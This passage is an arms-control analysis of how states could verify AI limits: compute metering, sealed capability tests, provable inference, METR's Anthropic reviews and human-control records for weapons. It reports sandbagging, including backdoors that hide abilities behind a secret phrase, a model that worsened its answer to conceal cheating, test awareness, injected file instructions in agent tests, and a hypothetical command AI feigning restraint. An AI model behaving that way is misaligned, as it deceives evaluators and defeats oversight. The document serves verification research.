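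Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips and did not extend the calculation to a whole site. If the same percentages applied to 10,000 chips, 41% would equal the work of 4,100 chips and 5.9% the work of 590. The forbidden job in the earlier example needed 2,000 chips. Measuring total energy could therefore rule out such a job only under the strictest assumptions, although the pattern of power draw over time might reveal it.

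### From the laboratory to a treaty

The physical cause of the rhythm should also be present in a real data centre, where large runs may be easier to detect than training on one chip. The power draw of a single A100 in training varied by only about 0.4% in each cycle, because it had no other chips to wait for. A building's meter would therefore probably miss a small military model trained on one chip.

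The detection rates are much less certain to carry over. Both current-probe studies used a single H200, with models of at most 21 billion weights. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulated training on published measurements, but they had to devise the simulated inference themselves and have not checked it against real power data, so a false-alarm rate calculated from it may be badly wrong at a real site. Public measurements are also scarce in related work. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on how data centres respond to grid disturbances and found no model of a particular facility that had passed a test against a new measured event.

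Ordinary efforts to protect the grid may be the biggest obstacle to using a single meter. The American utility Southern Company limits rapid power swings at large sites to 10 megawatts, which a job swinging by 28 megawatts would probably exceed. In the 100-megawatt cluster, software removed the swings from training and reduced performance by less than 3%. Honest operators therefore have good reason to remove the signal the verifier is looking for, and a flat power reading would not be evidence of cheating. Inspectors can put their meter between the battery and the chips if a battery smooths the power. But moving the meter may not help if software on the chips does the smoothing, and the verifier would then have to rely on faster probes or other evidence.

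Faster probes also reveal more sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical emissions to recover the design and weights of AI models, and even users' text. Few governments would let a rival keep such recordings from a military site, so the analysis would have to take place behind an information barrier that released only the alarms. Governments would probably accept a slow meter on the building's power supply more easily.

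If the treaty allows only inference at a site, the verifier has a fairly clear task, which is to check whether any training is taking place. If it allows some training there, the rhythm shows that training is taking place but not whether it is the permitted run. To find out, the verifier would have to re-run part of the declared work. The search would also have to cover slower cycles. In the simulation it covered cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it could miss a run that repeats every ten seconds. A wider search is possible but needs longer frames.

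A trial at a working data centre could settle many of these questions. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment. For a treaty, the trial should also include Chinese chips, ordinary grid smoothing and a separate team that tries to hide training from the detector.

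## Testing what another state's AI models can do

Chip counts, re-run samples and power readings all measure computation, but governments worry more about what the finished model can do. A limit on training compute only loosely constrains a model's capabilities, because developers can improve them without a larger training run.

Training methods keep improving, and Harack and colleagues assume that this progress may be rapid in judging whether a treaty could work. If new methods halved the compute needed each year, a run just under the limit would, after three years, match one that had originally needed eight times as much. METR, an American nonprofit that tests leading AI models, studied the pace of progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models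 on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

A state can also fine-tune a permitted model on specialised data. If fine-tuning took 1% of the 2.88 million chip-hours in the earlier example of a forbidden job, 20 chips could do it in 60 days. Tools can also make a model more capable, since a model that can run programs can test and correct its own work.

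Running a model for longer has a similar effect. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts and the user can recognise a correct answer, ten attempts give an 18% chance of success and 100 attempts give 87%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a rough guess by the analyst Peter Wildeford that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do.

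A compute limit still helps a verifier decide which models to test. Finding out what those models can do requires giving them tasks.

### A cross-border test, step by step

Suppose two states agree not to deploy any model that can break into the control systems of a power grid. They could check a model in five steps:

1. They agree on the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the score that counts as a breach, ideally following a common protocol. The tasks may still be a poor guide to the real danger, and Baker and colleagues treat the choice of a meaningful rule as a separate unsolved problem.
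2. The inspected state hands over a hash of the model's weights. This fixes the weights but not the rest of the system. The same weights may do far more with better instructions, more tools or a second model to check the answers, so the hash should cover the surrounding software as well.
3. The state loads the model into a facility that both sides trust, such as a trusted cluster. Software there confirms the hash and runs the tasks. A rigged facility could falsify the score or copy the model.
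4. The facility releases only the agreed result, perhaps a single pass or fail. This protects the model, but a state accused of a breach will want to see which tasks its model completed, and the answers may be exactly the information that both sides want to contain.
5. The verifier checks that the model in use is the one it tested. Otherwise the state could submit a weak model and deploy a strong one.

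Parts of this procedure have been tried. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute used security features in chips to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The partners were cooperating, but a rival might attack those features in the ways described earlier.

Checking that a particular model produced a reply has become easier in the past few months. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a developer commit to a model and then attach a cryptographic proof to each reply showing that this model produced it. The proof can be checked without seeing the model's weights. Anthropic mentions verifying compliance with rules on the pace of AI development as one possible use.

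*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test on an open-weight model with 400 billion weights. Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes and is needed only once for roughly 16 million requests. A single H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes around nine seconds. Checking the proof takes another 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. This is much faster than the 14-hour proof described earlier.

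Proving a reply still takes 72 to 94 times as much computing as producing it. Few operators would accept that for every reply, but proving one reply in 1,000 would add only 7% to 9% to the computing used to produce replies. As with re-run work, the operator would have to commit to its records before the verifier picked the sample.

A proof links one reply to one model. It cannot show that no other model was running elsewhere, so the verifier still has to account for all the chips. FlashProve also comes with no guarantee that its paper, computer-checked protocol and working code match exactly, so a treaty verifier would need someone to check this before relying on the system.

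### Secret questions and classified data

The inspected state wants its model to score low. If it learns the test questions in advance, it can train the model to fail them while keeping the underlying ability. The verifier should therefore keep the questions secret until the state has handed over the model's hash, and use new questions for each test.

The inspected state then has to accept a test that it cannot read. Baker and colleagues point out that it can still inspect the program that runs the test and confirm that the program outputs only a pass or fail. The verifier could also hand over a hash of the questions beforehand, which would later prove that it had not changed them. Neither measure shows that the questions are fair, and nobody can examine the whole test if the inspected state can't see the questions and the verifier can't see the model. Revealing a random tenth of the questions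 afterwards would help, though the verifier could not reuse them.

With FlashProve, a state could keep its model at home and send back answers with proofs, so it would not have to trust a foreign facility with the weights. But the state could then read the questions, because they would arrive on its own computers.

Tests of military ability are harder to arrange. A verifier testing whether a model can locate submarines would want to use realistic sonar recordings, but these would reveal what the verifier's own sensors can hear. The inspected state may have trained the model on secret recordings, and the model's answers could reveal some of what they contain. Public recordings avoid both problems, but a model that does badly on them may still do well on real military recordings.

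States could verify some limits without capability tests. Baker and colleagues suggest that states might restrict the use of weapons data in training, and that software in a trusted facility could search the training data for such material without showing the data to anyone. This search would catch a model trained on forbidden material but not one that had acquired the same ability from permitted sources.

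### Drawing out a model's ability

A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers failed to bring out its full ability. If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, testers who make only ten attempts will usually see only failures, while a state that makes 100 attempts will usually succeed at least once. The verifier needs to put in as much effort as the state could, including fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, which is possible only with access to the weights.

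A fixed list of questions is a poor way to test what a model can do, because a good tester reads each answer before deciding what to try next. Human inspectors could work like that, but they would see much of the model's output. To prevent leaks, Baker and colleagues consider isolating volunteer inspectors, or using AI agents and wiping their memory afterwards. In 2025 they thought it unclear when agents would be capable and reliable enough. Capability is less of an obstacle now, but someone has to supply the agent, and the best ones come from the two countries that would be inspecting each other.

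A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The inspected state could create a backdoor by training the model to fail dangerous tasks unless the request contains a secret phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase would see a model that appears harmless.

Models may also deliberately do worse on tests without being trained to. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a model that got hold of the answer key for its task, then deliberately made its answer worse because it reasoned that a perfect score might reveal the cheating. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model and raised the concern that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the company's tests of its behaviour.

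This evidence is indirect, because the first model was trying to hide its cheating rather than its ability, and the tests of Opus 4.6 examined how it would behave, not what it could do. But a model that can predict what testers will infer from a perfect score can probably do the same for a low one. A treaty test would also be easy to recognise, since few ordinary requests involve attacking a power grid and come from a sealed facility with no internet connection.

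Testers have reason to look further if a model's scores are inconsistent, for example if it writes excellent software but fails simple exercises in finding security flaws. They can also examine the model's internal activity. 80,000 Hours recounts a case in which Anthropic found activity associated with strategic manipulation while a model was hiding what it had done. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* judges that these methods cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept. For now, finding such activity would justify more testing but not an accusation.

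### One success and 300 failures

One success can show that a model has a capability. If the model breaks into a realistic copy of a grid control system under the agreed conditions, the verifier only has to rule out luck and check that the test materials did not contain the solution. The inspected state may demand a repeat, and the hash ensures that both runs use the same weights.

Failed attempts never prove that the model lacks the capability. If its true chance of success on each attempt is q, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, as with random samples of chips. That probability falls to about 5% when q is 3/n, so after 300 attempts that all fail, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under 1%, a state that made 1,000 attempts could still expect nearly ten successes.

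Even this bound applies only to the tasks, tools and instructions that the verifier used, and only if the model performed as well as it could. More attempts would lower the bound, but they would not show what the model could do with a secret phrase that unlocks hidden abilities or with a better tool invented later.

A treaty could allow for this by setting the forbidden score well below the dangerous level, though this would also rule out some harmless models. The treaty could also make each pass temporary. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating tests whenever a model's training compute or its score on a standard test has risen by a set amount. Fine-tuning and new tools should also trigger a new test, since they can add ability with very little compute.

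### What government testers have done together

An international network of government AI safety institutes has published three joint testing exercises. The second, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), examined safeguards in languages including Cantonese and Telugu. The third tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity.

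*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore-led part worked. The institutes took 158 tasks in English, most from public collections, and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks were plainly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the agent had to notice a risk for itself, such as a password in a text it was about to publish. The tools were simulated, so no real money could move.

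Two models served as agents. Two other models judged the agents' actions, as did people who knew the language. The researchers calculated a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which a person and a model judge disagreed about whether the agent had passed. They left out tasks the person could not classify.

This rate probably understates how much the judges differed. If one judge thought the agent had completed a fraud and the other thought it had stopped halfway, both recorded a fail and the method counted them as agreeing. The human judges could also consult the models' verdicts, which may have influenced their own. One of the two model judges came from a developer that claims support only for English.

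Disagreements of this kind would matter much more in a treaty test. If judges differed on 10% of 158 tasks, about 16 verdicts would be in dispute, and the overall score could shift by ten percentage points. The institutes had a shared guide and no reason to quarrel, but rival states would contest any verdict that decided whether one of them had broken the agreement. A treaty test should therefore use, where possible, tasks whose outcome software can check, such as whether the agent obtained a particular file.

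The member institutes also played unequal parts in the joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of all ten and found that those leading each exercise also ran the models. In the third exercise, France and South Korea ran variations of their own. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and translated and judged material in Kiswahili, but no document shows that it ran a model. The paper argues that an independent evaluator must be able to carry out and repeat its own tests. A state that only supplies questions cannot do this, so it has to trust the results it is given.

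The third report lists neither the United States nor China as a participant. Seah and colleagues also stress that they aimed more to improve testing methods than to measure the models. The exercises are good evidence that governments can agree on tasks, translations and scoring, but they did not test whether a government would hand its most capable secret model to a rival.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

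METR has had much deeper access to a developer. This began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of its first report on sabotage risk. METR cautioned at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. Still, in May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, partly because of weaknesses in a survey of how people used the model.

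The November assessment went further. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training, compute and the scores of unreleased models. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Even with this access, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

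Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of how fast training methods are improving, which a verifier would need to judge whether a compute limit still worked. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

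Access to the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report gave METR more precise figures than the public version contained. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from other figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

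A rival state would lack most of what made METR's work with Anthropic possible. Anthropic invited METR and stood to gain from a credible outside opinion. It could also show METR secrets that it would not show a competitor. A rival government has its own developers to help, so Anthropic's reason for redacting the report would apply to that government's inspectors from the start. They would probably get a pass or fail result from a sealed facility rather than months of internal scores that show how a model is developing. They also could not expect frank interviews if employees risked prosecution for saying too much.

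Treaty inspectors could have some advantages over METR. The agreement could forbid the inspected state from cancelling a check partway through. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions, but inspectors with a guaranteed right of entry would not face that pressure. The agreement could also adopt the rule that let METR disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

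## Evidence that a human controlled a weapon

A capability test shows what a model can do, but a limit on autonomous weapons concerns whether a person or a computer decided to fire. With the same drone, an operator can often either choose each target from the video or let the drone's computer choose. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that the only difference between the two modes may be a software setting.

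CNAS suggested a ban on a visible class of weapon, which would avoid the problem. But about 40 countries already own armed drones, and Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, does not expect them to give up these weapons soon.

### A difference that inspectors could measure

The negotiators of the INF Treaty had a similar problem, but they could solve it with a physical measurement. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile and permitted the longer-range SS-25. The two had the same first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Both also travelled on trucks, and The Moscow Times (2012) reports that Americans feared a banned missile might be hidden inside the slightly larger permitted one. But the SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one, and neutrons from a warhead pass through the wall of a missile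 canister, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons outside it.

FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the check worked. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both types at two Soviet bases. The team's Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. On later visits, inspectors measured each canister from outside while their hosts watched. If a reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50%, the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened, regardless of the readings. If three warheads give off about three times as many neutrons as one, inspectors using a 50% margin are unlikely to confuse the two types.

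Both sides also had to trust the detector. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* reports that when Sandia, an American laboratory, built a new version for New START, Russian specialists examined it for 30 days before approving it.

Inspectors have nothing comparable to measure on a drone. Unlike Soviet warheads, a drone's autonomous mode is software that its owner can delete before an inspection and reinstall afterwards.

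### What shows from the outside

A drone with neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator presumably works on its own. But a link does not prove that a human controls the drone, because it may also be able to attack without using the link, as Gubrud (2014) observes in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* Kallenborn thinks that the presence of AI chips also proves little, but that their absence would be strong evidence against autonomy. That seems too confident, because an ordinary processor can run a simple recognition program, and Kallenborn also mentions hobbyists who have built paintball guns that fire by themselves.

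Limits on range and flying time are easier to check. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, list size, weight, power, endurance and payload among the features that outsiders can observe and owners cannot easily change. They note that Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missiles, not just the nuclear-armed ones, because it was hard to verify what a missile carried. A cap on fuel or battery capacity would likewise restrict how far and how long a drone could search for targets, whether a person or software chose them. But if a drone can fly for an hour and the treaty lets it search for only ten minutes, inspectors would still have to check its software.

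The number of drones in an attack can also be a clue. Suppose a base has 20 control stations and 300 of its drones attack separate targets within a minute. Each operator would have had to direct 15 drones at once, so computers probably chose the targets. Altmann and Kallenborn both suggest looking for such patterns, and for reactions too fast for a person. However, people can choose fixed coordinates in advance for many drones, so observers would need to see the drones respond to events. A state could also avoid suspicion by keeping its autonomous attacks small and slow.

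Observers can sometimes see what kind of target a weapon attacks. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes allowing automatic defences against incoming missiles and shells, where people react too slowly, but never letting a machine choose human targets. Repeated automatic fire at people would be strong evidence of a breach, but a single death would not, because the weapon might have been aiming at something else.

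Wreckage offers further evidence. Ukraine and Russia have each fielded more than a million drones and lost many of them. Investigators can look for flight logs and video, and check whether a drone could receive commands at all. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and even an intact one may show only what it could do. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used it that way, but accepted that Turkish drones were capable of it.

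An owner could also give a demonstration, for example by cutting a drone's radio link over a test range to show that it holds fire. This would show only how the drone behaves with the software it carries that day. Watching military exercises has the same weakness, but Gubrud and Altmann expect powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing in autonomous mode, and large-scale testing would be hard to hide.

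Reviewing the software under controlled access seems more direct, but even clearly written code is hard to interpret. An owner can also disguise the code or, as CNAS warned, replace it after inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest fitting weapons with a device that alerts inspectors whenever the software changes. In a crisis, these alerts could do harm, because other states might mistake a routine update for a breach. Alternatively, the owner could store the permitted code on a chip that nobody can rewrite. Fixing a fault would then mean replacing the chip, and inspectors would still have to make sure that no other computer could fire the weapon.

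### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no autonomous mode. They propose that states instead keep evidence that a person controlled each attack, so that others can check it afterwards.

Their treaty would require every attack by an uncrewed weapon to have an accountable commander and an accountable operator, who could be the same person. The commander would need enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and would otherwise have to hold fire. The operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to attack it. If the equipment did not allow this degree of control, the operator would have to refuse to use it.

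The state would keep the full record of each attack and store a hash of the record in a "glass box", so called because anyone could examine its design. A second glass box would sit on the weapon. A treaty organisation would register all the weapons, inspect the boxes and collect the hashes. Anyone who stole the organisation's database would get only hashes.

In a hypothetical incident, a drone destroys a truck near a border, and the neighbouring state claims that no human chose the target. The system would work like this:

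1. The truck appears on the operator's screen at 14:06:50. The operator selects it at 14:07:10 and gives the order to fire at 14:07:30. The weapon works only if the operator and the commander have both inserted their personal electronic keys.
2. The control station saves a record of the period leading up to the order. It includes the video and data on the screen, the commands, the two identities, and film of the operator's hands on the controls.
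3. The glass box at the station calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the time of the order.
4. The glass box on the drone detects the launch at 14:07:32 and stores that time with a hash of the drone's own data. Immediately afterwards, it receives a copy of the station's hash over the radio link.
5. On their next visit, inspectors from the treaty organisation download the hashes and check that both boxes are working and correctly installed.
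6. When the neighbour complains, the organisation asks for the record. It calculates the hash again and compares it with the one it holds.

If the hashes match, the state has not altered the record since the glass box sealed it. The timestamps show that the order came before the launch, and the copy on the drone shows that the drone was in contact with that station. The film shows that the operator had the truck on screen for 40 seconds before ordering the attack. If the drone had attacked on its own, its box would show a launch without a matching order. To hide that, the state would have to tamper with the box or use an unregistered drone.

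Altmann's 2024 version lets the organisation open records at random as well as after complaints. If 5% of a state's attacks lacked a proper order, opening 59 random records would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The organisation would wait to open a record until it had lost its military value, probably for some months but not much longer than a year.

### What the seal cannot prove

A matching hash does not show that the record was true when the glass box sealed it. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. A state could feed staged video into the control station, but it would have to prepare the video before the attack. If it could break into the glass boxes, it could forge the record after the attack and replace the hashes at any time before the inspectors' next visit. Altmann suggests that the organisation could also collect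 hashes remotely, which would shorten this period.

An attack that a human did control could also look suspicious. If an enemy jams the radio link just after a launch, the drone never receives the station's hash. Investigators would have to rely on the station's record and the times in the two boxes.

Small drones that explode on impact are a bigger problem, because their glass boxes would not survive. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station before it strikes, and that the station calculate both hashes. But then neither hash would independently confirm the other. Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. This is plausible for large drones, whose attacks armed forces already record, but less so for a million disposable ones. Altmann also says the glass boxes still need development and testing, and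 that researchers need to study possible ways of cheating.

The scheme covers only uncrewed weapons. If software selects a building and a pilot bombs it, no glass box records the attack, even though the software may have influenced the choice of target more than it does in many drone strikes.

### When approval means little

Even a genuine video of an operator pressing a button does not show that the operator understood the decision or felt free to refuse. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

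The American war with Iran has made this question more pressing. The US military used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) says US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven. They struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The American commander in the region said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

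A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but the time spent on each decision depends on how many teams worked in parallel. Fifty teams could have spent 72 minutes on each target, while five teams would have had about seven minutes. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. The published totals do not include the number of reviewers or the time they spent on each target, and both are needed to judge the quality of the approvals. In O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, former officials suggest that the people behind these systems may be unable to keep up.

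People also tend to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. Just Security cites reporting that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends targets, often treated its output as though a human had made the decision. This is dangerous when the machine is often wrong. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Later versions may be much better, but an operator who always agrees with the machine corrects none of its mistakes, even if the log records many approvals.

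*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike in Syria that shows how a human decision can depend on a machine. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the people inside died. A survivor said that they were all farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected this claim. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026. A log would correctly record that a human ordered the attack, but investigators would also need to know what the commander had learned about the vehicle besides Maven's detection.

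Sealed records could also show that someone ignored a warning. During the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Common Dreams reported that lawmakers asked the Pentagon whether Maven identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human checked it. There is no public finding that AI was at fault, and Just Security cites later reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If those warnings had appeared on a screen that the system recorded, investigators could see who approved the strike despite them.

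Someone would still need the power to demand the record. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the United States for having no rule that requires an independent audit after grave civilian harm. A foreign inspector would start with less access than the leaders of the House committee that oversees the Pentagon, and even they did not know how the Pentagon was using AI in Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

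A treaty could make approvals better evidence of human control by requiring states to record how long each one took, how many targets each operator handled and how many the operator refused. If 10% of a system's proposed targets are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 proposals are all correct is about 0.003%, so an operator who approved all 100 almost certainly missed some errors. But inspectors would need a separate estimate of the error rate, and operators who expected their refusals to be checked could refuse a few targets at random. A better test would be to plant false targets in exercises and see whether operators notice them and whether their commanders accept a refusal.

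A second source of information would also help. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes an American bill that would, for five years, require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source. The sealed record could include that source, so investigators could judge whether it supported the attack. The source would offer no protection if it was as outdated as the data the AI had used.

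It would be harder to reconstruct how the machine reached its recommendation. In a sworn statement for a lawsuit, the Pentagon's AI chief said that a version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven that supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The Washington Institute says that Anthropic's Claude also worked within Maven. Film of an operator's screen would not show what each model had contributed. A Senate bill described by Just Security would require weapons systems to distinguish human from machine actions, which would at least show where a person had intervened. But none of the bills that Just Security compares specifies how much time, information or independence an operator needs.

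### Human decisions in nuclear command

Checking records months after a nuclear launch would be of little use, so evidence of human control would have to come beforehand, from equipment, exercises and false alarms.

A state could show foreign visitors a launch console at a training centre and demonstrate that it sends no order until two officers act. This would not expose the operational system, but the visitors could not tell whether the real consoles worked the same way or whether a computer could bypass them. The state could also deposit hashes of its exercise records and disclose a few of the records years later, once its procedures had changed. Those records might show officers questioning a warning or refusing an order. However, a state that knew it would have to disclose records could stage the exercises.

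Real false alarms would be more convincing evidence of human control. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. Procedure required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack, but he distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* treats Petrov's decision as an act of disobedience and asks whether military AI systems could allow for such disobedience.

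The Soviet Union would have complied with a rule requiring human authorisation of every launch even if Petrov had passed the warning on, because its leaders would still have made the final decision. The more important safeguard was that an officer could doubt the machine and act on his judgement. A record of the incident would have been good evidence of this safeguard, but it would also have shown the United States how to confuse Soviet satellites.

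AI could make such records less reliable. The same paper describes a hypothetical nuclear command system whose logs show every security check and every message from an ally in order, but whose AI model has disregarded the ally's confirmation and is recommending a first strike while appearing to urge restraint. Inspectors who saw only the logs could not rule this out. They would also have trouble deciding which systems to examine. The Pentagon's plan to link its forces' data and interpret it with AI includes nuclear command, so software far from any launch console could influence what leaders believe about an attack.

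No treaty provides for inspections of nuclear command systems. Even for missiles, states have granted only narrow access. *Radiation detection in treaty verification* notes that the neutron measurement was the INF Treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons. Command systems are more sensitive than missiles. An inspector who learned how a launch order reaches a submarine might also learn how to block it, and a state that feared this could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate. The political pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons therefore rest on each government's word.

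Inspectors could use the neutron detector to answer a single question from outside a closed canister. A similar check on nuclear command would need a physical sign that a person who was free to refuse had made the decision, and there is no obvious candidate.

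## Enforcing human oversight through cooperation between states

Because inspectors have nothing to measure in a command system, governments have so far mostly promised one another that people will stay in charge. Some promises concern human oversight, the general requirement that people supervise an AI system and can intervene. Others concern human control, the narrower requirement that a person makes or can stop a particular decision to use force. The promises between the United States and China include no inspections or stated penalty, so a state that breaks one faces consequences only if other governments, suppliers or courts impose them.

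### What Washington and Beijing have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was not a formal agreement. The promise is also narrow, since a leader who personally ordered a launch because of a machine's false warning would not break it.

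The 2026 promises began with talks about criminals and other non-state groups. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the two countries would draw up best practices to keep such groups from exploiting the most powerful models. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) notes in *Bessent* that Chinese state media mentioned only a discussion of issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls. This probably made it easier to accept, but it also set aside Washington's strongest bargaining tool.

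Less than a week later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and to create a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical descriptions of the deal. The White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and CBS News reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term. The next day China's State Council wrote "AI" throughout. The difference in terms probably matters little, but neither description defines an incident. If the software of an American drone failed and the drone strayed into Chinese airspace,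 each side could decide for itself whether the channel applied. By mid-November no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

The third promise is the hardest to pin down. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC what they had agreed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions from the same interview:

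- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

These versions would permit quite different things. A ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles would violate the first version but probably not the second. The third might allow a commander to give one order in the morning and let drones choose targets for the rest of the day.

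China's published account contains none of the three. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but he does not mention military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports that he used much the same wording at the White House two months earlier. Governments choose what to put in such accounts, so the omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong. But if a dispute arose, American diplomats would have to rely on their own minister's television interview. The presidents could settle the wording when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

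### Geneva drops the word "negotiate"

Most other governments want something firmer. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, and its 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. At their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted to finish within one year. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the legal news service Jurist describes the 98 as states that either support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

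The CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. Even if each of the 128 members independently had only a 1% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 72%. In Geneva, the objectors were known in advance. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

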